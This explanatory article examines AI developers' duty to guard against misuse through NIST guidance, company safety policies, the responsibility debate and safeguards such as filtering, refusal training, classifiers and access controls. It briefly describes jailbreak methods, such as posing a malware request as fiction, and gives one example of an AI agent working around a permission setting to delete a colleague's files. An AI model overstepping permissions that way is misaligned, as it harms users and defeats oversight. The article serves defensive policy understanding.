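# The responsibility of AI developers to design products against misuse and test them before release

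## What does it mean to make developers responsible for misuse?

Developer responsibility for misuse is the view that an organisation building an artificial intelligence (AI) product should guard against deliberate harmful use before giving outsiders access. The view mostly concerns general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and code, make images or carry out long tasks on a computer. Several governments, many safety researchers and the larger AI companies hold some version of it, but they differ on how far the duty goes and on what a developer should do when a product does badly in testing.

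On this view, developers should design a product to do people good, work out how someone could use it to cause harm, and test for that thoroughly before release. These duties are hard to separate because the same ability can often be used for good or harm. A model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and thieves who want to break in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the common term "dual-use" for such models.

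Governments have given developers far more detailed guidance on preventing harm than on doing good. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government began with the opportunities of AI and advised developers to weigh a model's potential benefits when they assess its risks, but the nine processes it described all concern safety. NIST's later guideline for developers has the same emphasis, treating benefits as a reason to accept more or less risk. Neither document sets a standard for how much good a product must do.

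In this debate, "responsible" mostly means having a duty to take care in advance. Someone who uses an AI product to commit fraud is still guilty of the fraud. Whether the developer must also pay for the damage is a legal question.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to harm others, against the developer's rules. In its draft guideline, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST similarly defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. The risk depends on both the probability and the magnitude of the harm. The guideline does not cover accidents.

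Everyday cases show where the lines run:

- Misuse: a man has a chatbot write text messages that pose as a bank, and sends them to pensioners.
- Accident: a cook asks a chatbot how long to boil home-canned beans, gets a wrong answer in good faith and makes the family ill.
- Harm to the user: a lonely teenager spends six hours a day with a companion app and stops seeing friends.
- A model acting on its own: an office worker asks an AI agent to free up disk space, and the agent works around a permission setting and deletes a colleague's files.

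The distinction matters for testing. A developer can look for accidents by asking the model ordinary questions and counting the errors. Misuse involves an opponent who will rephrase, lie and try again, so the tester has to play that opponent. Official reports draw similar lines. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) separate malicious use from malfunctions, where they also put loss of control over a model, and from systemic risks such as effects on jobs. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on how organisations handle AI failures, lists misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as different sources of harm. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for AI.)

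Misuse is difficult to identify partly because it depends, by definition, on intent, and a model receives only the user's words. A toxicology student and a poisoner can type the same question. A developer therefore has to work with things it can observe or control, such as what the model can explain, who has an account, and whether a series of requests forms an alarming pattern.

### The range of misuse

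Much of the documented misuse involves using AI to commit familiar crimes. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images of real people made without their consent. They consider it well documented that these harms occur, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. AI can also be used for harassment. Someone with a grudge can produce a degrading fake picture of a classmate, or a week's worth of abusive messages, in minutes. NIST includes child sexual abuse material among the harms that developers should manage now.

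Cyberattacks come next in severity. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools to assist their operations. Biological and chemical weapons are the most severe case, and the evidence there comes from tests before release. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because these tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That result leaves the models' safety unproven, but it falls well short of showing that a novice with the model would succeed.

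Companies' formal safety policies concentrate on the most severe kinds of misuse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that biological weapons and cyberattacks were among the threats they most often covered. Cohere, a Canadian developer, was unusual in naming child sexual exploitation. METR's summary of the threats in each policy does not mention fraud, though developers do forbid it in their terms of use. The most elaborate testing is for harms that are rare or have not yet happened, so a statement that a company "tests for misuse" leaves unclear which kinds it tests for.

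### Developers, deployers and users

Several parties usually handle a model, and each sees and controls something different. The developer trains the model and first makes it available. A deployer builds it into a product, such as a tutoring service for schools, and offers that product to users. One company can fill both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

| | What it can see | What it can control |
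|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data; what the model can do with its safeguards off; requests, if the model runs on its own servers | What the model learns, what it refuses, who gets access and in what form |
| Deployer | Its customers, the purpose of the service, the conversations in its own product | Added instructions and filters, account checks, the tools it connects to the model |
| User | Their own purpose and the answers they get | What they ask, what they do with the answer, whether they report a flaw |

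NIST addresses its guideline mainly to the initial developer, which knows the most about a model's design and baseline abilities and can reduce risk early for every product later built on it. NIST does not exempt others, such as deployers, which inherit the model's risks and can raise or lower them through their own choices. A tutoring company, for example, knows that its users are fourteen years old, which the developer may not. The developer may notice the same suspicious pattern across fifty products when each deployer sees only part of it. Someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several services can avoid detection by both.

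NIST also gives roles to cloud companies, app stores, websites that host models, and outside evaluators. Cloud companies can protect a model from theft, while app stores and hosting websites can set terms of service and watch for abuse. In its November 2026 bulletin, NIST listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

### Access, safeguards and jailbreaks

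How much a developer can do after release depends on how it releases the model. A model's abilities lie in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. If the developer keeps the weights on its servers, users reach the model through a website or an app, and other firms' software reaches it through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then watch for misuse, close accounts, strengthen a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. NIST warns that once weights are widely available, the options for rolling back a model or stopping its spread are severely limited. It suggests that developers consider offering a model through an API first, to learn its effects before they publish the weights.

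Some cases lie in between, such as when a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers but lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). NIST notes that this can also weaken safeguards, since a customer could train the model on dangerous material or make it refuse less often.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, describes five that are in current use. Developers work on the model itself by filtering dangerous material out of the training data and then training the model further, for example to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is in use, they control who gets access and monitor what goes in and out, often with a classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers. The fifth safeguard is evaluation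 before release, which does not block anyone by itself, but its results inform the conditions of release and the design of the other four.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. The attacker might present a request for malware as a scene in a novel, or surround it with text that confuses the model. NIST distinguishes this from stealing a model's weights, which gives the thief access the developer never granted. A jailbreaker abuses a legitimate account, so good computer security does little to stop them. In January 2025, NIST described safeguards as often brittle because models trained to refuse a request would often comply once an attacker reworded it.

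Outsiders learn about this work mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models on the tests they ran and the results. NIST recommends similar documents, which it calls transparency reports. These should describe the test methods and results, the safeguards in as much detail as a developer can reveal without making them useless, and the steps that deployers should take. One reason for outside checks is that developers write system cards about their own products.

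### From a list of practices to a draft standard

The UK government published its 2023 paper on 27 October, a few days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Six of the paper's nine processes, including evaluation and red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker), came from commitments that leading companies had made that July. The government added misuse prevention and monitoring, audits of training data, and "responsible capability scaling". Under this last process, a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, decides which safeguards each threshold requires, and prepares to pause if those safeguards are missing. The government stressed that none of this was mandatory. It aimed the paper at the few companies with the most capable models and did not expect the same of smaller firms.

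Sixteen companies then made promises of their own by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to METR, they agreed to publish protocols for evaluating their models for severe risks and for reducing those risks. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, some of them before the summit. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployed models, and nine state when the company would halt a deployment. Only seven include a commitment on elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance. Without that effort, a test can miss a dangerous ability that a determined attacker would find.

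The US government went further into working detail. NIST's AI Safety Institute issued a first draft of its guideline, numbered NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on it, and the second draft followed on 15 January 2025. It is voluntary. It also puts more weight than the first on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. The second draft has seven objectives:

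1. *Identify potential misuse risk.* Before training, the developer forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use. It writes threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, through what chain of tasks and to what harm, and estimates how likely and how serious each harm is.
2. *Plan to manage misuse risk.* The developer decides which safeguards each ability would call for, sets aside the time and staff, and fixes what it will do if they prove inadequate.
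3. *Protect the model from unauthorized access.* This covers outside thieves and disloyal employees. If safety depends on keeping the weights secret, the developer should build the model only once it has dealt adequately with the risk of theft.
4. *Measure misuse risk.* The developer tests what the model can do on relevant tasks, and has red teams try to get past the safeguards.
5. *Mitigate misuse risk before deployment.* The developer adds safeguards in proportion to the risk and assesses what risk remains. If that is too much, it considers changing or delaying the release. NIST advises leaving a margin of safety, since attackers go on learning after the tests end.
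6. *Monitor and respond to misuse.* The developer watches for abuse, prepares for incidents, and protects and rewards outsiders who report flaws in good faith.
7. *Disclose misuse risk management practices.* The developer publishes transparency reports and shares verified cases of misuse with others who can act on them.

In this scheme, testing before release is one of seven steps, and it depends on the first, because a developer can only test for threats it has thought of. NIST concedes that a developer could follow all the practices and people could still misuse its model.

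There is no sign that NIST finished the guideline or formally withdrew it. Comments closed on 15 March 2025. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the draft as "processing consultation" from that day and records no later step. NIST has since turned to narrower documents. In January 2026 it opened comments on a draft about automated tests of language models (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). On 24 November 2026 it opened comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already have (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*). Both drafts concern measurement, the fourth objective. For the other six, NIST's most detailed advice on misuse is still the January 2025 draft.

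## Why should a developer answer for what users do?

One argument for holding developers responsible is that they know the most about their models, which is why NIST addresses its guideline mainly to them. Critics answer that the user is to blame, that a developer often cannot tell a harmful request from an innocent one, and that other defences work better. Each side is right about some kinds of misuse, and both err mainly when they treat fraud, hacking and bioweapons as a single problem.

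### The case for responsibility

People who can foresee that their product will help someone do serious harm should take reasonable steps against it if they can. Safety engineers already apply this idea to ordinary products. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which says designers should anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The term covers predictable human behaviour, which is broader than deliberate harm.

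The public seems to reason similarly. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to judge the parties in short stories about a bank hack. In one story, a malicious user told an AI system to hack the accounts. The developer had found in pre-release tests that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants blamed the user most, but judged the developer best able to foresee the harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a developer to know what its system can do, while a user may give the order without knowing whether it will work.

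In another version, the developer had skipped the tests, and participants judged it about as harshly. The two stories also differed in other ways, since in the second the user asked only for money and the AI chose the crime. Still, the result is no evidence that people excuse a developer for skipping the tests.

Foreseeability is a poor test of a developer's responsibility when a product can do almost anything. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) imagines a world of people without higher reasoning, in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling it. If sellers must answer for every foreseeable use, this seller must answer for everything people do with that intelligence. This is a good argument against requiring developers to prevent every misuse they could imagine, but it is much weaker when testers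 have found a specific ability and can describe specifically how it could lead to harm.

A developer also controls things that nobody else does. Ball opposes making developers pay for misuse through the courts, but he lists tasks for which only the developer of a leading model could take primary responsibility. They include making the model resist jailbreaks, watching for illicit requests and giving the government models to test before release. This control matters because people do not usually blame someone who could not have prevented the harm. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a paper on AI agents that hack, treats reasonable foresight and sufficient power to prevent harm as the ordinary conditions for blaming a toolmaker. Both can weaken over time. For example, if a customer replaces the language model inside a hacking tool, the tool's maker is less able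 to predict or limit what the tool does.

Ball recounts that legal scholars in the mid-20th century used economics to argue that manufacturers should bear the costs their products impose on other people. One principle from this school, which Guido Calabresi did much to develop, is that a loss should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose a filter would cost a developer $2 million a year and stop $20 million of fraud, while banks would have to spend $10 million to stop the same fraud. Society saves $8 million if the developer does the work, regardless of who is to blame.

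American credit-card law has a similar effect. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that cardholders can challenge unauthorised charges above $50. This gives banks a reason to invest in security even though they did not commit the fraud. For AI, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several economic analyses that find developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. In those analyses, the businesses that operate a model can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than they do.

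However, this argument does not always make the developer responsible. An email provider may be able to stop a fraudulent message more cheaply than the company whose model wrote it, in which case the same argument makes the email provider responsible. Deciding who should be responsible requires comparing costs for each kind of misuse, which few people have done.

Developers profit from their products, and it is unfair to take the gains from a risky activity while leaving the losses with strangers. Even the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two leading critics of current safety practice, write in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers should morally bear some of the social costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models…* (2023), a paper on whether public weights could help many people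 obtain pandemic viruses, proposes compulsory insurance as a way to make developers who publish model weights pay for harm. But profit is a better reason for developers to pay for harm than to test their products. It also leaves their share unclear, because users get much of the benefit of a general technology.

Finally, one design choice can reach millions of people. Singhal gives the example of a skewed guideline for the workers who rank a model's answers during training. Unless a later check catches the flaw, it reaches every deployment of the model at once. Similarly, a model with a weak refusal will make the same mistake for every attacker who finds the right wording. Excessive caution also does more harm at this scale, since one badly set filter can obstruct every nurse and security engineer who uses the product.

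### What a duty to do good adds

A developer whose only duty was to avoid enabling harm could meet it by releasing nothing, or by releasing a model that refused any doubtful request. A duty to benefit people rules out both. If a hospital's security engineer asks for help finding a flaw and the model refuses, the developer has failed that engineer, and perhaps the patients too.

The duty also requires a developer to consider a product's benefits. Anderljung and Hazell discuss DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothes from photographs. It had so few legitimate uses that society would have lost almost nothing if a restriction had made it worthless. But withholding a model that finds software flaws also deprives defenders of it. A developer that takes the duty to do good seriously might give hospitals and power companies access before the general public.

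Governments have not said how much good a product must do, so this duty mostly requires a developer to weigh the legitimate work a safeguard would prevent against the misuse it would stop.

### Neutral tools and free wrongdoers

One objection is that tools are neutral and only people do wrong. Singhal retells the French sociologist Bruno Latour's account of the American gun debate, in which one camp blames the gun and the other blames the person holding it. Latour rejected both views because neither the gun nor the person acts alone. An angry man with a gun can do things that he could not do, and might not have considered, without one.

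Makers also choose which uses their tools make easy. Anderljung and Hazell mention commercial drones that come with "geofences", virtual boundaries at which the drone warns its operator and hovers in place. The drone's maker has made one kind of misuse harder, though it hasn't prevented all misuse. Examples like this refute the claim that design is neutral, but they don't establish how much design work a developer owes.

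A more serious objection is that, even if design matters, another person's free and knowing choice breaks the chain of responsibility. On this view, a man who decides to defraud pensioners is alone responsible for the fraud. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré observed that people tracing the causes of an event give special weight to free and deliberate human acts. Carro and Lagnado cite later experiments that confirmed this.

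The usual reply is that someone else's choice does not excuse a person who carelessly failed to guard against it when they should have. A pharmacist who leaves the morphine cupboard open cannot use the thief's free choice as an excuse, because the lock was there to prevent theft. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the same reasoning to harmful acts by AI systems themselves, treating those acts as the risk that the developer created and failed to reduce. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, apply it to misuse, noting that nuclear plant operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the plant's security was inadequate. They think AI companies should be liable in a similar way.

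This reply works when a developer knew of a specific danger and left out a reasonable precaution, but not when the developer took reasonable care and a skilled attacker got through anyway. The nuclear comparison is also limited, because a nuclear plant can keep the public out, while a chatbot company offers its product to the public.

Users remain responsible for misuse even when the developer is responsible too. How much blame a fraudster deserves is a separate question from what precautions the developer owed beforehand. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes a stronger view from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that everyone who causally contributes to a harm is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. That default seems too broad on its own, since it could include the author of a chemistry textbook in the training data. Asking who could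 foresee the harm and prevent it narrows the group of responsible people considerably.

However, people's judgments of a user can depend on whether a developer is also involved. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their stories, ratings of the user fell, even though participants rated each party on a separate scale. The drop was smaller when the user had ordered the hack than when the user had only asked for money. Public campaigns against developers could therefore make some people more lenient towards users, although the argument for developer responsibility does not justify this.

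### Guns, cars, chemicals and software

Both sides argue from older products, and none of them is a close match.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and produces every answer. This makes it more like the operator of a shooting range, who can watch customers and turn them away, than a gun maker, which loses sight of a gun once it is sold. Many people hold the shooter responsible and not the manufacturer, which seems to support the user-only view, but the comparison with gun makers fits better when a developer publishes a model's weights.

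Expectations of manufacturers can change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of motoring people did not consider safety the carmaker's responsibility. But the history of cars gives only weak support to a duty to guard against misuse, because seat belts protect people from accidents, and few people blame the carmaker when a driver steers into a crowd on purpose.

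Chemicals are a better precedent for controlling access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments restrict the finished weapons and certain ingredients, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest that companies that make chemicals to order should screen their customers. But inspectors can count and trace drums of chemicals more easily than a model's answers, which anyone can copy. Anderljung and Hazell also observe that much of the export control connected with the convention limits access to materials rather than to information about their toxicity or how to make them. The precedent therefore supports checks on laboratories and suppliers more directly than it supports refusals by a chatbot.

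Critics of restrictions get their best examples from software. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it. The government later withdrew those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also point out that programs that search for software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download these programs, and they became important tools for defenders. But none of this earlier software could do most of an attacker's skilled work. Someone using a traditional flaw-finding tool still has to understand the result and write the attack, while a current AI agent can often do much of that too.

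Ball prefers to compare AI with the telephone network and the electricity supply. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, nor would anyone sue a power company because a customer misused electricity. But unlike a phone line, which only carries a swindler's words, a model can write them. Ball acknowledges that many industries with such legal protection are also among the most heavily regulated in America. Their history is an argument against lawsuits over misuse, but it still allows for giving developers other duties.

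### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that a model can lack the information needed to recognize misuse. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment, may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. Nothing in that text is malicious, and the harm comes from the attachment, which the model never receives. The only way to stop a model from ever writing a phishing email would be to have it refuse to write emails at all.

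*AI as Normal Technology* extends the argument to longer attacks. An attacker can use separate requests to find an employee's public posts, write a personal message that steals their password, and then use the password. Only the attacker's own program shows how the steps fit together. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that controls on the model will either block too much honest work or fail against an adversary who combines abilities that look harmless. Like NIST, they call trained refusals brittle, and they think the problem is unlikely to be fixable. "Brittle" was a fair description of most models in early 2025. Some developers' safeguards have since become much harder to break, but better resistance to jailbreaks does not help when the email a model is asked to write looks innocent.

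They still want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. They first made the same exception for sexual images of adults made without consent, but corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture has agreed. Even so, they think a blanket refusal to produce nudes can be worthwhile, because society loses much less than it would if models refused to write emails. They therefore concede that restricting a model can be justified even when it lacks context, depending on how much honest use the restriction would prevent.

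The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe argues in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong at the model and others at the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli make a related distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They use "downstream" for safety in a particular context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, and "upstream" for properties that hold across contexts, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

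A developer can also collect some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking users' credentials, such as their institution, and sorting a model's answers into risk categories. A verified virologist could then receive an answer about advanced virology that the model withholds from others. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that an account with hundreds of requests is easier to judge than a single request, and they want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

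These replies are strongest where few people have a legitimate need for the information and the possible harm is severe, as in advanced virology. They are weaker for phishing, because marketing departments, charities and school secretaries all need to write persuasive emails, and no credential would distinguish them from a careful fraudster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a developer is the right party to test for misuse it cannot prevent. They argue that a company that builds a powerful test attack may have to admit it is knowingly selling a model that hackers can use, so it has a commercial incentive not to find out. They want outsiders to lead this testing and use the results to warn defenders. Their worry about incentives is plausible, but it supports outside testing in addition to the developer's own, because a developer that stopped testing would be less able to fix the problems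 it can fix.

### Defences in society

If a model cannot detect phishing, other defences have to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour email scanners, browser warnings and staff training, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message. Against biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous supplies. Screening by a DNA supplier still works if an attacker uses a stolen model, a foreign model or no model. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general aim "resilience", the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

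Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge two weaknesses in outside defences. First, these defences impose a great cost on the rest of society, which conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that developers should pay a share. Second, they depend on governments that have been slow to act. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, and name schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies as poorly defended. Better defences may take years to reach these institutions, which leaves them exposed in the meantime to misuse of newly released models.

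Some harms are also hard to stop once an attack is under way. Anderljung and Hazell, writing at GovAI, describe misuse as a series of stages. Someone acquires the necessary abilities and uses them, other people try to limit the harm, and then society responds, for example by punishing the offender. They agree that action at the later stages can usually be more precise, because more facts are known by then. But for chemical weapons they favour acting early, because an attacker has a vast choice of targets and punishment comes too late for the victims.

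Defences against misuse don't all have to be in one place. Whether a control on the model is worthwhile depends on how much protection it adds to the other defences and how much honest use it prevents.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Restrictions on what AI companies may release do burden people who have done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that these limits fall on toolmakers and honest customers, while the wrongdoer may go elsewhere. They expect governments that try to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands to need increasingly intrusive rules, including licences and limits on models with public weights. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that such rules would concentrate the market. If most products then relied on a few models, an attacker could exploit the same weakness in all of them, and only researchers inside the companies that make those models would have the access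 needed for safety research.

Some opponents also object on free speech grounds. *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, by the US think tank TechFreedom, defends the public's right to receive information from a model. The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes this, arguing that nobody communicates anything when an AI system produces text.

Most of these complaints concern state control. A developer that tests its own model and refuses a narrow class of requests does not limit how many companies may build AI. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary evaluation before release as one of the less extraordinary measures on their scale, and say it could give defenders more time to prepare. But even a voluntary safeguard can harm honest users more than it protects everyone else.

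Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to think about that cost. Let *M* be the total harm from misuse of a model and *B* the total value of its good uses. A restriction removes a fraction *m* of the harm and a fraction *b* of the value. It does more good than damage when *mM* is greater than *bB*, or equivalently when

(*M* / *B*) × (*m* / *b*) > 1.

They call the first fraction the value ratio and the second the targetedness ratio. (One sentence in their paper inverts the second fraction, but their equation matches the version here.) The value ratio depends on the number of misuses and good uses, and on how much each matters. The targetedness ratio depends on how often the restriction catches real misuse rather than honest use, and on how much it affects each when it catches them.

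Suppose the benefits of a model's good uses are twenty times the harm from its misuse, so the value ratio is 0.05. A filter that stops 60% of the harm and loses 2% of the value has a targetedness ratio of 30. The product is 1.5, which is above 1, so the filter is worth having if it is cheap to build and does not invade people's privacy. If the same filter lost 10% of the value, the targetedness ratio would be 6 and the product 0.3, and society would be better off without it. Restricting a model can therefore be worthwhile even when the model does far more good than harm, provided that the restriction is precise.

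Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting an ability makes most sense when later defences are inadequate, the potential harm is large, and a targeted restriction exists. They reach different conclusions about drug discovery and phishing. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The program listed more than 40,000 in a few hours on a 2015 laptop, some with a higher predicted toxicity than the nerve agent VX. For programs like this, Anderljung and Hazell favour access through an API, with filters on toxic results and an approval process for researchers who need them. For phishing, they expect a model's refusals to interfere noticeably with honest writing, and think the most effective measures may be those that protect the recipient. They largely agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on phishing.

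The formula is hard to apply because nobody has good figures to put into it. Anderljung and Hazell call for empirical estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost when policies restrict AI, and that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are little more than personal judgement. The problem is worst for biological weapons, where *M* depends on a very small probability of an enormous loss. The formula is still useful for exposing one-sided arguments, in which someone cites only the harm that a filter would stop or only the honest users it would annoy.

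### Where the sides really differ

The critics accept more developer responsibility than the titles of their work suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse some requests and hosts to monitor for misuse, and Ball expects developers to work on jailbreaks. Supporters of restrictions, such as Anderljung and Hazell, accept that much of the defence against common crimes belongs elsewhere, so the remaining disagreements between the two sides are narrower.

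One disagreement is about how much of the danger comes from requests that a developer can recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard phishing as typical of misuse. They say that most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary biology, so a developer could guarantee that a model never helped only by making it refuse all bioengineering requests. Their opponents think a developer can block the most dangerous specialist help with only modest inconvenience to honest biologists, and that this is worth doing even if some attackers find another way. Tests can settle part of this dispute by measuring how much a model helps attackers and how much harmless work its safeguards block.

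Kapoor and Narayanan believe that restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most, because models with public weights follow close behind, and they want governments to focus on resilience instead. Even a delay that short can be useful, since a hospital can repair a lot of software in a few months. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects two assumptions behind *AI as Normal Technology*: that strict limits will slow AI progress, and that there is no need to prepare for dangers that are not yet immediate. If AI abilities improve faster than institutions can adapt, the case for holding back a particular model gets stronger.

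The sides also disagree about what to do while the evidence is uncertain. Kapoor and Narayanan ask for stronger justification when a government restricts people who have not caused harm, especially if the harm has not yet occurred. Anderljung and Hazell are more willing to act early when the possible harm is very large and later defences are weak. Better tests would narrow this disagreement but not remove it, because it is partly about whether the honest users of a model that was safe to release or the victims of one that was not should suffer from a mistake.

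People who agree on the duty disagree about how to enforce it. Kierans and colleagues want clear rules that make developers liable, with limits on liability for those that earn a certificate. Ball fears that people would sue the richest company instead of the most culpable one, and that judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the first safety standards. Ball proposes instead that government-licensed private bodies set the standards and audit developers. Developers that pass would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by others unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

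## How can a product be designed to be useful and hard to misuse?

Developers can try to prevent misuse at several stages of building a product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, reports that its members usually combine measures, so that someone who gets past one still faces the others. The measures fail in different ways and burden different people.

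### From purpose to refusal

A developer first decides what the product is for. A reading tutor for ten-year-olds doesn't need to browse the web, run code or alter photographs, and leaving those features out prevents many kinds of misuse while taking almost nothing away from the pupils. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't rely on a narrow purpose, so has to write down which uses are forbidden. These rules give the developer grounds to close a fraudster's account, even though they won't deter a determined one, and engineers can use them to decide what the later safeguards should block. The rules have to be specific to be useful in these ways. "No hacking" is little help, because it would also forbid a bank from testing its own defences.

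The developer then chooses the training data, and can use keyword searches and classifiers to remove documents such as weapons instructions. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that a model never acquired. But the research that teaches a model about dangerous viruses also teaches it about vaccines, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all such material would make models much less useful to scientists, doctors and security staff. Filtering can also fail, because a model may work out a dangerous method from harmless chemistry, and a user can paste the missing material into the conversation. Researchers have tried to make finished models "unlearn" particular knowledge, but a little further training may bring it back. Filtering matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can remove many other safeguards.

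Next, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It shows the model examples of good refusals and good answers, then rewards the responses that human raters or another AI system prefer. This stops casual wrongdoers who simply ask. But the model keeps the ability to help them, so a jailbreak can still draw it out. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an attacker who can fine-tune the model can sometimes undo this training with a few dozen harmful examples. The training also frustrates honest people whose questions sound bad, such as a crime writer who asks how a character might poison a rival.

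### Safeguards around the model

Classifiers check conversations while people use the product, and a developer can replace one in weeks without retraining the main model. Each check takes computing power, which is one reason to screen in two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a two-stage system for cybersecurity. A "probe", which reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model. Both results then determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

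Limits on tools and features restrict what a user can do with an answer. An assistant that writes a scam message does less damage than one that also sends it to 50,000 phone numbers. Developers can cap the number of requests, require the user's approval before the model sends or buys anything, or run the model's code on a machine with no internet connection. These limits also take some automation away from honest customers.

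A narrow product can also make a risky ability available to more people. Claude Security scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access directly, but every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

Account checks, such as requiring a phone number, payment card or identity document, make it harder for a banned user to return or for one person to open thousands of accounts. They also require users to give up some privacy, exclude people without the right documents, and can be bypassed with a stolen card. Sometimes they don't establish what the developer needs to know about a user. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company suspended both models for everyone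 because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Tiered access gives vetted users, such as the verified virologist in Wybitul's proposal, abilities that the developer withholds from the public. Vetting takes time and favours well-known institutions, and the extra access makes a vetted user's password more valuable to a thief.

Finally, the developer keeps records and acts on what it finds. With logs, it can detect a harmful project that someone has split into pieces, close accounts, and warn other companies. This often happens only after the first harm, but it may prevent more. The main drawback is reduced confidentiality. From June 2026 Anthropic required 30-day storage of all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' traffic, and promised not to train new models on it.

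Some customers objected. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system that keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. By default, the customer also does any human review. That protects a law firm's clients, but it relies on the firm to investigate its own staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no stored records.

### Why most flags are false

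Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore catches 95 harmful conversations, misses 5, and wrongly flags about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 527 is correct.

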